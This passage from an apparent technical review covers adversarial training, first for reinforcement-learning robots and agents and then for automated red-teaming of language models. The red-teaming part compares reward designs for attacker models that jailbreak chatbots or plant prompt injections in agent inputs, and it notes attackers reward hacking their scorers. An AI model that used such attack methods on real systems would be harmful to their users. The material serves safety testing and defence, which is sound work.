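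No perfect agent is available to supply the first term, so Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second learner, the antagonist. The adversary builds an environment, and the antagonist and the victim each attempt it several times. The adversary and the antagonist learn to widen the gap between the two scores, while the victim learns to close it. The antagonist's score doesn't depend on the victim, so the victim can close the gap only by raising its own score. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) therefore describes both learners as maximising their own returns.

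Dennis and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with a clear difference between success and failure, minimising the largest regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists. The minimax objective doesn't guarantee this. If one maze in the set is impossible, every policy has the same worst case, so the objective can't distinguish a good policy from a useless one.

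Victims trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar, hand-designed environments than victims trained in random environments or against a minimax adversary. This is evidence that they generalise, but the environments weren't designed to exploit a particular victim, so they are a weaker test than a new adversary would be.

Regret is also hard to estimate. To reduce noise, PAIRED subtracts the victim's average score from the antagonist's best score over several attempts. Suppose the victim and antagonist both succeed 90% of the time in one maze and never in a harder one that a better agent could solve. With four attempts each, the average estimate is about 0.10 for the first maze and zero for the second. The adversary therefore gets a higher reward for the maze the victim has almost mastered than for the one it has yet to learn.

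The estimate can also reward luck. If both learners succeed in half of their attempts, at least one of the antagonist's four attempts succeeds about 94% of the time, so the estimate averages about 0.44. But the true regret is zero if the failures come from randomness that no policy could overcome.

### Leaving part of the return attainable

Schott and colleagues instead keep the adversary hostile but limit what it may destroy. For each state and action, they compare the best attainable return without an attack, *Q*(clean), with the best attainable return under the strongest attack, *Q*(worst). A permitted attack must satisfy

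*Q*(attack) ≥ *Q*(worst) + *α* × [*Q*(clean) − *Q*(worst)]

If the two returns are 10 and 2 and *α* is 0.7, a policy that has adapted to the attack must still be able to achieve a return of at least 7.6, though the current victim may do much worse.

Their example is a robot crossing a narrow bridge. On open ground, the adversary can blind the robot almost completely because the robot has room to recover. On the bridge, the same attack would make crossing nearly impossible. The limit on the attack's strength therefore has to vary from place to place instead of staying fixed for the whole task.

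The best adapted policy is unknown during training, so Schott and colleagues instead use a copy of the victim that lags slightly behind it. A neural network predicts the copy's return under attacks of different strengths. The algorithm considers 40 strengths and finds the largest that meets the condition. It then draws the actual strength at random around that value, so the network also gets data on weaker and stronger attacks.

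The choice of *α* affects whether the victim learns to take a safer route. Suppose a short route returns 10 normally and 2 under the worst attack, while a longer one returns 8 and 6. If the attack pushes each return down to the permitted minimum, the victim faces these values:

| *α* | Short route | Longer route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (worst case) | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
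| 1 (no attack) | 10.0 | 8.0 |

At *α* = 0.7 the victim goes back to the short, exposed route. Under the general rule that Schott and colleagues derive, the victim switches to the safer route only if the gain in the worst case exceeds *α*/(1 − *α*) times the loss in normal conditions, apart from a correction term. If the strongest attack reduces every return to the same minimum, the victim's ranking of routes never changes. The victim may learn to recover better on a dangerous route, but the attacks give it no reason to avoid that route.

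In the grid where worst-case planning avoided the goal, planning with *α* = 0.3 reached it. Schott and colleagues then tested the method on a simulated running robot whose observations the adversary distorted. Against a robot that was no longer learning, a smaller *α* produced more damaging attacks. But the robots that trained with *α* between about 0.5 and 0.8 coped best with strong distortions, and those trained at 0.3 did worse despite facing a more damaging adversary. The most robust robot, trained at 0.7, also beat robots trained on distortions of random sizes and robots trained on a fixed size, which were robust mainly near that size.

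These tests varied the strength of the distortions but built them all by the same method, so they show robustness to unfamiliar strengths of the same kind of attack, on one task.

### Easing off when the victim is in danger

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found that a minimax adversary kept a simulated walking robot close to falling, so the robot rarely experienced good walking. Their method, RACER, changes the adversary's reward to

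*r*(adversary) = −[*r*(victim) + *R*(*s*)]

where *R*(*s*) measures how much danger the victim is in. It is a weighted sum of the amounts by which quantities such as height, posture and speed pass chosen thresholds. For the walking robot, danger begins when the torso drops below a height of 1.2.

Suppose the robot earns 0.8 per step when walking well and 0.2 when stumbling with its torso 0.3 below the threshold. A minimax adversary gets −0.8 when the robot walks well and −0.2 when it stumbles, so the adversary gains 0.6 by causing a stumble. If height has a weight of 1 in the danger term, a stumble gives the adversary −0.5, and its gain falls to 0.3. With a weight of 3, a stumble gives it −1.1, so it earns more by letting the robot walk well.

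The penalty depends only on the victim robot's state, so the adversary receives it even if the robot stumbled on its own. The adversary can avoid further penalties by letting the robot recover, as intended, but the penalty also discourages it from ever pushing the robot into danger. If the penalty weights are too high, the robot may get little practice at recovering.

On the walking task, weakening the attacks in dangerous states gave higher and steadier returns than ignoring danger. Strengthening them in those states made training much less stable. This comparison supports weakening the attacks rather than strengthening them, though it comes from only one task.

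The robustness test was stricter than in most of these studies. After training, the researchers froze each victim and trained a new adversary to minimize its return. The table gives the victim's average return over five training runs, with the standard deviation. The middle method, which RACER builds on, comes from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023). It keeps both players' actions partly random and makes the adversary more rational as training goes on.

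| Task | Minimax reward | Gradually more rational adversary | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker running | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper standing | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah running | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Balancing a pole | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but the spreads are wide, especially for the hopper, and the methods' averages are close on the pole task. RACER includes a second change, which keeps the victim's and the adversary's estimates of future return from becoming too inconsistent. Removing either change lowered performance, so the reward explains only part of the gain. Wu and colleagues didn't attack the ordinarily trained robots, so the table doesn't show how much robustness adversarial training added.

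These results are about the victims. They don't show whether RACER's adversary was more or less damaging than the others, because each adversary trained against a different victim.

### Self-sabotage in cooperative games

The minimax reward fails in another way when the adversary and the victim are supposed to cooperate. If two cooks share a reward for serving soup, an adversary playing one of them can reduce the victim's reward to zero by refusing to cook. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage because the adversary acts against its own interests in the game.

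One of their examples amounts to the following game, in which both players receive the number shown.

| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A minimax adversary always plays E, and the victim can't counter it. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary's policy to be rational, meaning the best response to at least one policy a partner might play. This rules out E, which is never the best response. C is best if the partner plays A, and D is best if the partner plays B. Against a victim that always plays A, the adversary now plays D, and the victim can learn from this to play B more often. If the victim plays A and B equally often, it gets an average of 0.5 against any rational adversary.

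Requiring the adversary to be rational changes nothing in a strictly zero-sum game, because the attack that hurts the victim most is also the adversary's best response to the victim.

Rational Policy Gradient enforces the requirement through an extra agent called a manipulator. The adversary trains mainly to do well in a separate copy of the game, with the manipulator as its partner, and never trains directly to hurt the victim. The manipulator learns to play so that the adversary picks up habits that hurt the victim. To do this, it calculates how a change in its own play would alter the adversary's next learning step. The designer discards the manipulator after training.

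Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in a grid game where two players collect coins and score when their colours match. Neither player can see the other's position. The table shows the victim's average reward, so a lower number means a more damaging attack. The last attack combines rationality with regret to search for behaviour that another partner could handle but the victim can't.

| How the victim trained | Minimax attack | Rational attack | Rational regret attack |
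|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a minimax adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| With PAIRED's regret reward | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| With a rational regret reward | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The minimax attack does the most damage but reveals nothing about the victims' weaknesses, because it defeats every victim by collecting no coins. The rational attack barely hurts the victim that trained with copies of itself, although the regret attack exposes a serious weakness in that victim, so a rational adversary can miss failures. The victim that trained against a rational adversary scored 0.72 against the regret attack, which it had not trained against, while the self-trained victim scored 0.16. This is evidence of robustness to a new kind of adversary, though in one small game.

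In the cooking game Overcooked, the rational adversary reduced a victim's score from 240 to 4.6. The victim relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, so the adversary learned to move the other way. An engineer can fix that weakness in the victim, but not a low score caused by a partner that refuses to cook.

Sabotage can also make two policies seem to have incompatible strategies when they don't. One way to train a diverse pair of policies is to reward each for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with the other. In one Overcooked kitchen, policies trained this way scored 240 with a copy and 1.25 with each other, because the cooks blocked the plate dispenser whenever they met a different partner. With the rationality requirement, both scores were 240, which suggests that the kitchen allows little real variety in strategy.

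Requiring an adversary to be rational doesn't make it friendly. In the game of chicken, where both players lose 10 points if they collide, the rational adversary always drives straight, because this is the best response to a partner who swerves. Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that training produces truly rational policies.

### Language-model agents

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models together, an adversary and a victim, to make a tool-using agent safer. The adversary writes a complete task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' outputs. The victim attempts each task several times. A third model scores each attempt +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for doing the legitimate part of the work, so the victim can't earn full marks by refusing everything. The adversary's reward for a task is the negative of the victim's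 average reward.

Both models learn through GRPO, which needs rewards that differ within a group. If the victim gets −2 on every attempt, the adversary earns its maximum of +2 but the victim learns nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore weight each task by how much the victim's rewards vary:

*w*ᵢ = 1 + *λ* × (*σ*ᵢ − average *σ*) / (largest deviation from the average *σ*)

Here *σ*ᵢ is the standard deviation of the victim's rewards on task *i*, and *λ* sets the strength of the weighting. The weight multiplies the updates of both models but does not change their rewards.

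Suppose the adversary writes three tasks. The victim always fails the first, succeeds fully in half its attempts at the second, and always succeeds at the third. The standard deviations are 0, 2 and 0, and with *λ* = 0.5 the weights are 0.75, 1.5 and 0.75. The victim learns more from the second task. But the weights only shrink the adversary's advantages from +1.22, 0 and −1.22 to +0.92, 0 and −0.92. Training still pushes the adversary, less strongly, towards the first task, from which the victim learns nothing. A regret reward would change which task the adversary prefers, provided the regret estimate was good.

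Wang and colleagues measured both outcomes separately, using starting scenarios held out of training. The adversary's success rate against the original victim rose from 55.81% before co-training to 92.59% after it. The final adversary succeeded 49.82% of the time against the final victim. The attacks had become more damaging and the victim more robust, but neither change could be seen from the 49.82% figure alone. The adversary also improved against models it hadn't trained with, from 43.7% to 80.7% against Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5.

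The attacks from other sources come from existing benchmarks. The first two columns of figures give attack success rates in percent, and the last gives accuracy on ALFWorld, which tests planning without attacks.

| Training | Agent-SafetyBench | MCP Security Bench | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.11 | 60.43 | 30.28 |
| Fixed adversary | 31.01 | 38.64 | 30.89 |
| Co-trained, no weights | 22.91 | 32.89 | 36.70 |
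| Weights for the adversary only | 14.13 | 28.47 | 29.05 |
| Weights for the victim only | 15.52 | 34.92 | 34.25 |
| Weights for both | 17.84 | 31.25 | 43.72 |

The victim became more robust when the adversary learned alongside it than when the adversary was fixed, even though the fixed adversary also wrote new tasks throughout. Whether shared weights help depends on the goal. Weighting only the adversary's updates gave the lowest attack success on both benchmarks, while weighting both the adversary's and the victim's updates gave a much more capable agent.

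The benchmark attacks were new to the victim, but many probably fell into familiar categories, since training covered six broad ones, including prompt injection and misleading tool descriptions. The adversary may not have kept using all six as its success rate rose. Tava's adversaries, including the one trained together with its victim, used a narrower range of attacks as they became more successful.

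### When the worst case is the right target

Some designers need the minimax objective despite these problems. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, point to safety-critical uses, where robustness helps avoid catastrophic failures. If a victim earns a reward of at least 3 against the worst adversary within some limit, it earns at least 3 against every adversary within that limit, whereas low regret does not guarantee a minimum reward.

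Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route that returns 10 on dry ground and 1 on ice, or a slow route that returns 4 on dry ground and 3 on ice. The fast route's largest regret is 2, on ice, and the slow route's is 6, on dry ground. Minimising regret selects the fast route, while the minimax objective selects the slow one. If a return of 1 means that the robot has injured someone, the designer should want the slow route. Reward-preserving attacks have a similar weakness, as the example of the exposed route showed.

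Training guarantees a floor on performance only if it finds the minimax solution, which *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* describes as typically difficult with neural networks. The floor also covers only attacks within the chosen limit, and it is worthless if the limit is so loose that no policy can do the task. Xu and colleagues describe a compromise in which the designer specifies a range of plausible probabilities for different conditions and trains for the worst probabilities in that range. This tends to produce less cautious policies, but the designer must know something about how often each condition occurs.

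A designer can also use one adversary reward for training and another for testing. RACER's victims trained against an adversary that eased off when they were in danger, and were then tested against a new one that did not. If a victim fails the test, the designer has found a real weakness, even if the training attacks were gentle. If it passes, how much that shows depends on how thoroughly the new adversary searched for attacks.

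## Experiments on rewarding variety in language-model attackers

An adversary can attack a chatbot with any text, so how well it tests the chatbot depends heavily on whether it keeps varying its attacks. In each round of training, the adversary writes a request, the chatbot answers, and a scorer rates the answer. In many of these experiments, the scorer is a classifier that estimates the probability that the answer is harmful, and an attack counts as successful if the estimate is above 0.5.

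An adversary that has barely begun training still writes varied requests, but most of them fail. A bonus for variety may therefore seem to preserve variety when it has only slowed the adversary's learning. The fairest comparison is between adversaries with about the same attack success rate.

### Paying only for success

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary using a classifier's prediction as the reward, with an added KL penalty. The reward includes no bonus for new kinds of attack, so the theory predicts that the adversary will learn a narrow range of attacks unless the penalty is strong.

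In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), the researchers normally gave their adversary extra reward when the requests in a batch differed from one another. When they removed this term, both the adversary looking for toxic answers and the one looking for false answers collapsed onto a very narrow set of requests. One request from the toxicity adversary was just two common words repeated several times. The collapse was plainly severe, though the paper gives examples rather than counts.

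### Rewarding unfamiliar text

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added novelty bonuses that give the adversary a larger reward when its request has a low similarity to past requests on either of two measures. The first, SelfBLEU, measures how many words and short phrases a request shares with earlier ones. The second is the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a text's meaning as a direction in space. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

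Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, reimplemented this method as a baseline. They weighted each similarity term at 1 and a bonus for randomness at 0.01, and compared each request with those from the last ten batches. An attack that the adversary hasn't used for ten batches therefore counts as new again, so the adversary could rotate among a few old attacks.

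The bonus also applies to failed attacks, so a failure can receive a higher reward than a success. Suppose a success adds 1 to the reward, and two similarity scores, each between 0 and 1, are subtracted from it. A successful attack that scores 0.9 on both measures receives 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8, while a failed attack that scores 0.1 on both receives 0 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2.

This may be why the bonus did badly in a later comparison. Kwon and colleagues trained one adversary with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and another with PPO and the curiosity bonus. The bonus cut the success rate from 91.70% to 36.75%, while the number of clusters among the successful attacks rose only from 3 to 4, well within the variation between runs.

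In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) also found that training with a novelty bonus was unreliable. Against one victim, Gemma 3 4B, their adversary's success rate averaged about 67% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Those figures are consistent with two runs that almost always succeeded and one that almost never did.

### How distance can rise while families disappear

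Even a bonus that works as designed may reward the wrong kind of variety. Suppose an attack's embedding depends on its topic and its attack family, and that topic accounts for 80% of the similarity between two attacks:

similarity = 0.8 × (1 if the topics match, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × (1 if the families match, otherwise 0)

The table compares an invented adversary at two points in its training. The adversary uses its topics and families equally often. Distance is 1 minus similarity, and the last column groups attacks whose similarity is at least 0.7.

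| Stage | Families | Topics | Average distance | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Late | 1 | 10 | 0.72 | 10 |

Early on, two random attacks share a family one time in five, so their average similarity is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. Later, they always share a family but share a topic only one time in ten, so the average falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The average distance more than quadruples and the number of clusters rises tenfold, even though the adversary now uses only one of its five families.

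The 80% figure is made up, but *PIPETTE* describes the same imbalance in real attacks. The similarity of whole texts depends mostly on details of the task, such as email addresses and account numbers, so two attacks can share almost no words and still work in the same way. According to the paper, the developers of RL-Hammer, an earlier adversary, tried bonuses for low word overlap and for embedding distance, and reported that the adversary earned them by changing its wording and capitalisation or by adding irrelevant text.

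Yun and colleagues saw a similar problem with topics. Adversaries trained with a novelty bonus or as GFlowNets produced attacks with fairly high embedding distances, yet the sample attacks from each fell into a single category of harm, privacy for one and non-violent crime for the other. They therefore proposed categorical distance, a measure that uses the scorer's 11 categories of harm. The distance between two attacks is 0 if they fall into the same category and 1 otherwise, so the average is the chance that two random attacks belong to different categories.

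This is a better measure of topics but a poor measure of attack families, because one trick may work in every category. A tester needs variety in topics to learn what harm the victim can be made to do, and variety in families to learn how its defences fail.

### Choosing the goals in advance

One remedy is to stop the adversary from choosing the topic. Beutel and colleagues produce a varied set of goals, then reward the adversary for pursuing each goal in a different style from its past attempts. In the example above, the topic term always contributes 0.8 for two attacks on the same topic, so the adversary can increase the distance between them only by changing families, though a real adversary could change its wording instead.

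Their adversary often found at least one successful attack for each goal. They measured this with a cumulative success rate, which counts the most effective attack found up to each step. This rate can't fall as the adversary makes more attempts, and it doesn't depend on whether those attempts differ. It is therefore evidence that the adversary could reach the goals, but not that it found many ways to reach each one.

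*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* goes further by giving the adversary both a goal and a way to disguise it. The researchers chose 15 training goals and asked a larger model for 100 examples of each goal and 20 ways to disguise a request. Each of the 36,220 training inputs specified the goal, example and disguise for the adversary to use.

Training raised the success rate on these goals from 33.89% to 85%, and on six goals held out of training from 20.87% to 29.35%. The trained adversaries' successful attacks were on average slightly less varied than the untrained model's, as measured by embeddings. The inputs are probably much of the reason variety fell so little while success rose so much, since the adversary tended to use the disguise it received. But this kind of variety is limited to what is on the larger model's list.

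### A bonus that helped one run and ruined another

The same researchers also tried a diversity term. They collected attacks written by the untrained model, then rewarded the adversary during training for writing attacks unlike those.

The term worked fairly well in one configuration. Success on the training goals fell slightly, but success on the held-out goals rose, and the successful attacks became more varied than even the untrained model's. In the configuration that had performed best without the term, training collapsed and the adversary almost never succeeded on the training goals. The two configurations used different victims and judges, and the collapsed run made three passes through the data instead of one, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the collapse.

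The researchers weighted the two rewards equally, which may have contributed. Their appendix lists a reward of 0.2 for a successful attack, although the main text lists 1.0 for their best scheme. If the appendix is right, lowering the average similarity by 0.2 would add as much reward as turning a failure into a success. This can't be the whole explanation, because the appendix lists the same reward values for the run that worked.

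Another weakness of the design is that the collection never changes, so an adversary could keep earning the full bonus by repeating one attack unlike anything in it. This doesn't seem to have happened in the successful run, where the attacks also became less similar to one another. Even so, when the researchers read attacks from adversaries trained with the term, they couldn't identify any additional features, although the embedding measure had improved.

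Earlier experiments with a single goal produced simpler attacks and more reward hacking. When the goal was to obtain malicious software, the scorer checked only whether the victim's answer contained code. The adversary learned to make a vague request for a script, which earned the reward whether or not the script could do any harm. If an input contained an example attack, the adversary sometimes copied it.

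The researchers found no significant reward hacking when they used many goals. They had also switched from a simple scoring program to a language model that checked each answer against a list of questions, so the new scorer may also have contributed to the improvement.

### Sampling attacks instead of maximising reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming and Safety Tuning*, trained the adversary as a GFlowNet, which samples attacks in proportion to a reward. According to Yun and colleagues, the reward for an attack *x* was

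*R*(*x*) = *p*(reference)(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*)

where *r*(*x*) is the scorer's average rating and *p*(reference)(*x*) is the probability that the reference model would write the attack. Sampling in proportion to this reward gives exactly the shares that are optimal under a KL penalty.

If this adversary is more varied than one trained by PPO with the same penalty, the difference must therefore come from the training method rather than the target. The likely reason is replay: PPO learns from fresh attempts, whereas an adversary trained with the GFlowNet objective can learn from stored attacks, so it is less likely to forget one that worked early in training.

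Kwon and colleagues argue that this training is unstable and propose Stable-GFlowNet, which compares attacks in pairs. They had each adversary write 1,024 attacks on the same victim, the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and counted clusters of similar embeddings among the successful attacks. The last column of the table gives the average number of successes per cluster.

| Adversary | Success rate | Clusters | Successes per cluster |
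|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.70% | 3 | 313 |
| PPO with curiosity | 36.75% | 4 | 94 |
| GFlowNet | 93.75% | 18 | 54 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36% | 75 | 1 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55% | 134 | 7 |

PPO, the GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet have nearly the same success rate, so success rate doesn't explain the large differences between their cluster counts. The comparison is less fair to Jailbreak-R1, a larger model that Kwon and colleagues used as released, without training it on this victim. Almost every one of its 75 successes formed its own cluster. It would have needed nearly 13,000 attempts to get as many successes as Stable-GFlowNet, and the experiment doesn't show how many clusters it would have found by then.

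### What produced the extra clusters

Kwon and colleagues changed both the training objective and the limits on implausible text. The table gives the number of clusters for each combination.

| Limit on the text | Usual GFlowNet objective | Pairwise objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| KL-style term | 14 | 20 |
| Minimum total log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Minimum for the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

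With no limit, both adversaries exploited the classifier's scores for gibberish and found no successful attacks. The KL-style term multiplies the reward by the reference model's probability, which stops the gibberish but also keeps the adversary close to what the reference model would write.

The other two limits reject text that scores below a threshold and don't otherwise change the reward. A minimum on the total log-probability penalises long attacks. If each token has a log-probability of −1.6, a 50-token attack totals −80 and passes a threshold of −150, while an equally fluent 100-token attack totals −160 and fails. Kwon and colleagues instead average the log-probabilities of the few least likely tokens, so a long attack can pass as easily as a short one.

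Under the usual objective, this limit alone raised the count from 14 to 67, a larger gain than the pairwise objective produced when added afterwards. With the KL-style term still in place, the pairwise objective raised the count only from 14 to 20. This fix for instability therefore helped more once the adversary was free to move away from the reference model.

A further change made the adversary ignore pairs of attacks with nearly equal rewards, because the victim's answers vary between attempts and small differences in reward may be noise. This change raised the count from 108 to 121 and the success rate from 82.9% to 92.2%.

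Clusters may still reflect topics rather than attack families. Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by retraining the victim to refuse one adversary's attacks and then attacking it with another adversary. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 22.53% of the time against the victim retrained on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, while the ordinary GFlowNet succeeded 0.03% of the time against the victim retrained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks. The two adversaries had been about equally successful against the original victim, so this is good evidence that Stable-GFlowNet's attacks covered more of the victim's weaknesses.

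### Retraining the victim so that old attacks stop paying

Yun and colleagues instead changed the victim. Their method periodically trains the victim to refuse the successful attacks collected so far. It then resets the adversary to its starting state and empties its store of past attacks, so the adversary has to find new attacks that work.

In the theoretical example, three families of attacks succeed 60%, 50% and 10% of the time, and an adversary rewarded only for success learns to use only the first. If retraining cuts that family's success rate to 2%, the second becomes the best choice. If another round of retraining does the same to the second, the third becomes the best. Three adversaries trained in turn would therefore find all three families without any bonus for variety, even though each used only one.

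Resetting the adversary may be important, because updating the victim didn't keep the adversary's attacks from narrowing in Tava's experiment. Yun and colleagues argue that without a reset, the adversary may keep reusing attacks it has already learned.

After the last round, they pool the attacks from every round and train a final adversary to imitate them. The table compares this adversary with an ordinary GFlowNet adversary that made the same number of scored attempts. The right-hand columns show results from the retraining test described above. All figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

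| Victim | GFlowNet, original victim | Active Attacks, original victim | Active Attacks, victim retrained on GFlowNet's attacks | GFlowNet, victim retrained on Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 90.7 | 77.4 | 31.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.6 | 85.6 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.3 | 94.0 | 26.2 | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.6 | 98.0 | 31.3 | 0.3 |

The Qwen success rates of 0.07% and 31.28%, which Yun and colleagues describe as an improvement of more than 400 times, come from two different adversaries attacking two differently trained victims. The ratio is also almost meaningless because the lower rate is so close to zero. On Llama the lower rate is zero, so the ratio would be infinite.

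The Mistral result is more convincing because the two adversaries were equally successful against the original victim, so a difference in overall success can't explain the advantage of Active Attacks. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the 31.3% figure has a standard deviation of 19 points across runs. On Qwen and Llama, Active Attacks gained variety but lost 13 points of success against the original victim.

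The method found attacks in 6 of the 11 categories of harm, and variety levelled off after five rounds. The count of six is somewhat too high, because one of the sample attacks was an ordinary medical question that the classifier had placed in the category for specialised advice. The retraining added only about 6% to the training time, and the Qwen victim then did about as well as before on six general benchmarks. These benchmarks don't test whether it had begun to refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks.

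Retraining the victim can hide failures from a tester as well as reveal them. If a victim that has learned to refuse one family of attacks also starts refusing a related family, the adversary may never find the second, even though it would have worked on the original victim. This helps if the aim is to make the victim safer, but it leaves the list of the original victim's failures incomplete.

### Rewarding strategies not yet covered

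*PIPETTE* tries to reward new attack families directly. It studies indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. It calls a way of diverting the agent a "strategy", which is close in meaning to an attack family.

A language model first reads each successful attack and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out the details of the task. The method turns these descriptions into embeddings and looks for a small set of components, called a dictionary, that can be combined to reproduce them. An attack may use several components at once. When a new attack arrives, the method finds the components closest to it, and another language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the attack. Rescaling the rating to lie between 0 and 1 gives an explainability score, and the bonus is

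coverage reward = success × (1 − explainability score)

A successful attack rated 5 has a score of 1 and earns no bonus, while one rated 2 has a score of 0.25 and earns a bonus of 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is, which avoids the problem with the curiosity bonus.

The method rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals because, with a fixed one, the adversary could keep earning the bonus by repeating a single new strategy, as it could with the fixed collection described earlier. If the dictionary were built only from recent attacks, the adversary could return to old ones, so *PIPETTE* keeps the old descriptions and adds only new ones that the current dictionary explains poorly.

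Giving the bonus only for successes makes it a weak incentive to try attack families that rarely succeed. Suppose a success is worth 1, a completely new strategy adds a bonus of 1, and the adversary already knows a family that succeeds 60% of the time, which earns 0.60 on average. While it is new, a family that succeeds 50% of the time earns 0.50 × 2 = 1.00 on average, so the adversary has a good reason to switch. A new family that succeeds 10% of the time earns only 0.20. *PIPETTE* partly counters this by standardising each reward separately within a group of attacks before adding them, so a lone attack that earns the bonus gets a large advantage, just as a lone success does.

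### Does strategy coverage make a better test set?

The researchers compared their adversary with RL-Hammer and with PISmith, which rewards randomness in token choice but reduces that reward once its attacks begin to work. Each adversary attacked an agent built on Qwen3-4B in 560 simulated tasks. The researchers then retrained the agent on the successful attacks and tested it on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attack methods absent from its training. The last two columns give the success rate of the most effective method, so a lower number means a more robust agent.

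| Adversary | Training tasks with a successful attack | Successful attacks collected | After retraining by reinforcement learning | After retraining by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| *PIPETTE* | 70.54% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |

Attacks that succeed more often aren't necessarily more useful for retraining an agent. PISmith succeeded on twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer, but after reinforcement learning, the agent retrained on PISmith's attacks was much less robust than the one retrained on RL-Hammer's. After imitation, the agent retrained on PISmith's attacks was slightly more robust. On another model, Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith's attacks were less useful than RL-Hammer's under both kinds of retraining.

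PISmith and *PIPETTE* had nearly equal success on the Qwen training tasks. On the 40 test tasks, the difference after reinforcement learning was 19 failures against 8, which is fairly strong evidence even with so few tasks. The difference after imitation was 5 against 1, which could easily be chance. *PIPETTE* also gave the most robust agent on Llama, but its adversary had succeeded on 41% of the training tasks there, compared with only 27% for PISmith, so that comparison doesn't hold success equal.

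*PIPETTE*'s adversary kept a version of PISmith's reward for randomness, so the coverage reward is a plausible cause of the improvement. The researchers acknowledge that the adversaries also differed in how they sampled attacks and how many they collected, so those differences could also explain it.

Another test supports the explanation based on strategies. The researchers built a dictionary from each adversary's successful attacks at successive points in training and measured how well it explained attacks from one of the unseen methods. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after early training even though its adversary kept succeeding. *PIPETTE*'s score reached about 0.60. Its adversary has an advantage on this measure because it was trained on a reward built from the same kind of score, but the retrained agent's resistance to unseen attacks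 doesn't depend on that score.

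## Training records of language-model attackers that narrowed

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a method that trains an adversary and a victim together using GRPO. The paper reports that the adversary settled on a few kinds of attack. Tava then reproduced the narrowing with a simpler reward and later tried to trace its cause.

### AdvGRPO's few framings

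In AdvGRPO, the adversary first trains against a frozen victim, then takes turns training with a new victim, ten steps at a time. When Bullwinkel and colleagues skipped the first stage, the victim dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. Half of the requests in the victim's training are harmless, so it can't earn a high reward by refusing everything.

The scorer, GPT-4.1, rates the victim's answer out of 10 for relevance, harm and detail. The adversary's main reward is

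relevance × (harm + detail) / 200

so a detailed answer to the wrong question earns nothing. A second reward, with half the weight, rates the attack itself for staying faithful to the goal, following the strategy in the adversary's instructions and reading fluently. This second term is a shaping reward.

Training an adversary built on Qwen2.5-14B against a frozen GPT-4.1 raised the success rate of its single attacks from 23.3% to 79.1% on held-out requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A version that could continue the conversation for up to five turns improved from 59.1% to 90.0%, and succeeded 88% to 93% of the time against three models it hadn't trained with.

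Co-training also made the victim safer. Training with the 14B adversary reduced the victim's rate of harmful answers from 18.8% to 4.7% on the HarmBench benchmark, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of attacks found in real use. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the adversary's narrow range of attacks may explain why the second rate stayed high, but they didn't test the idea.

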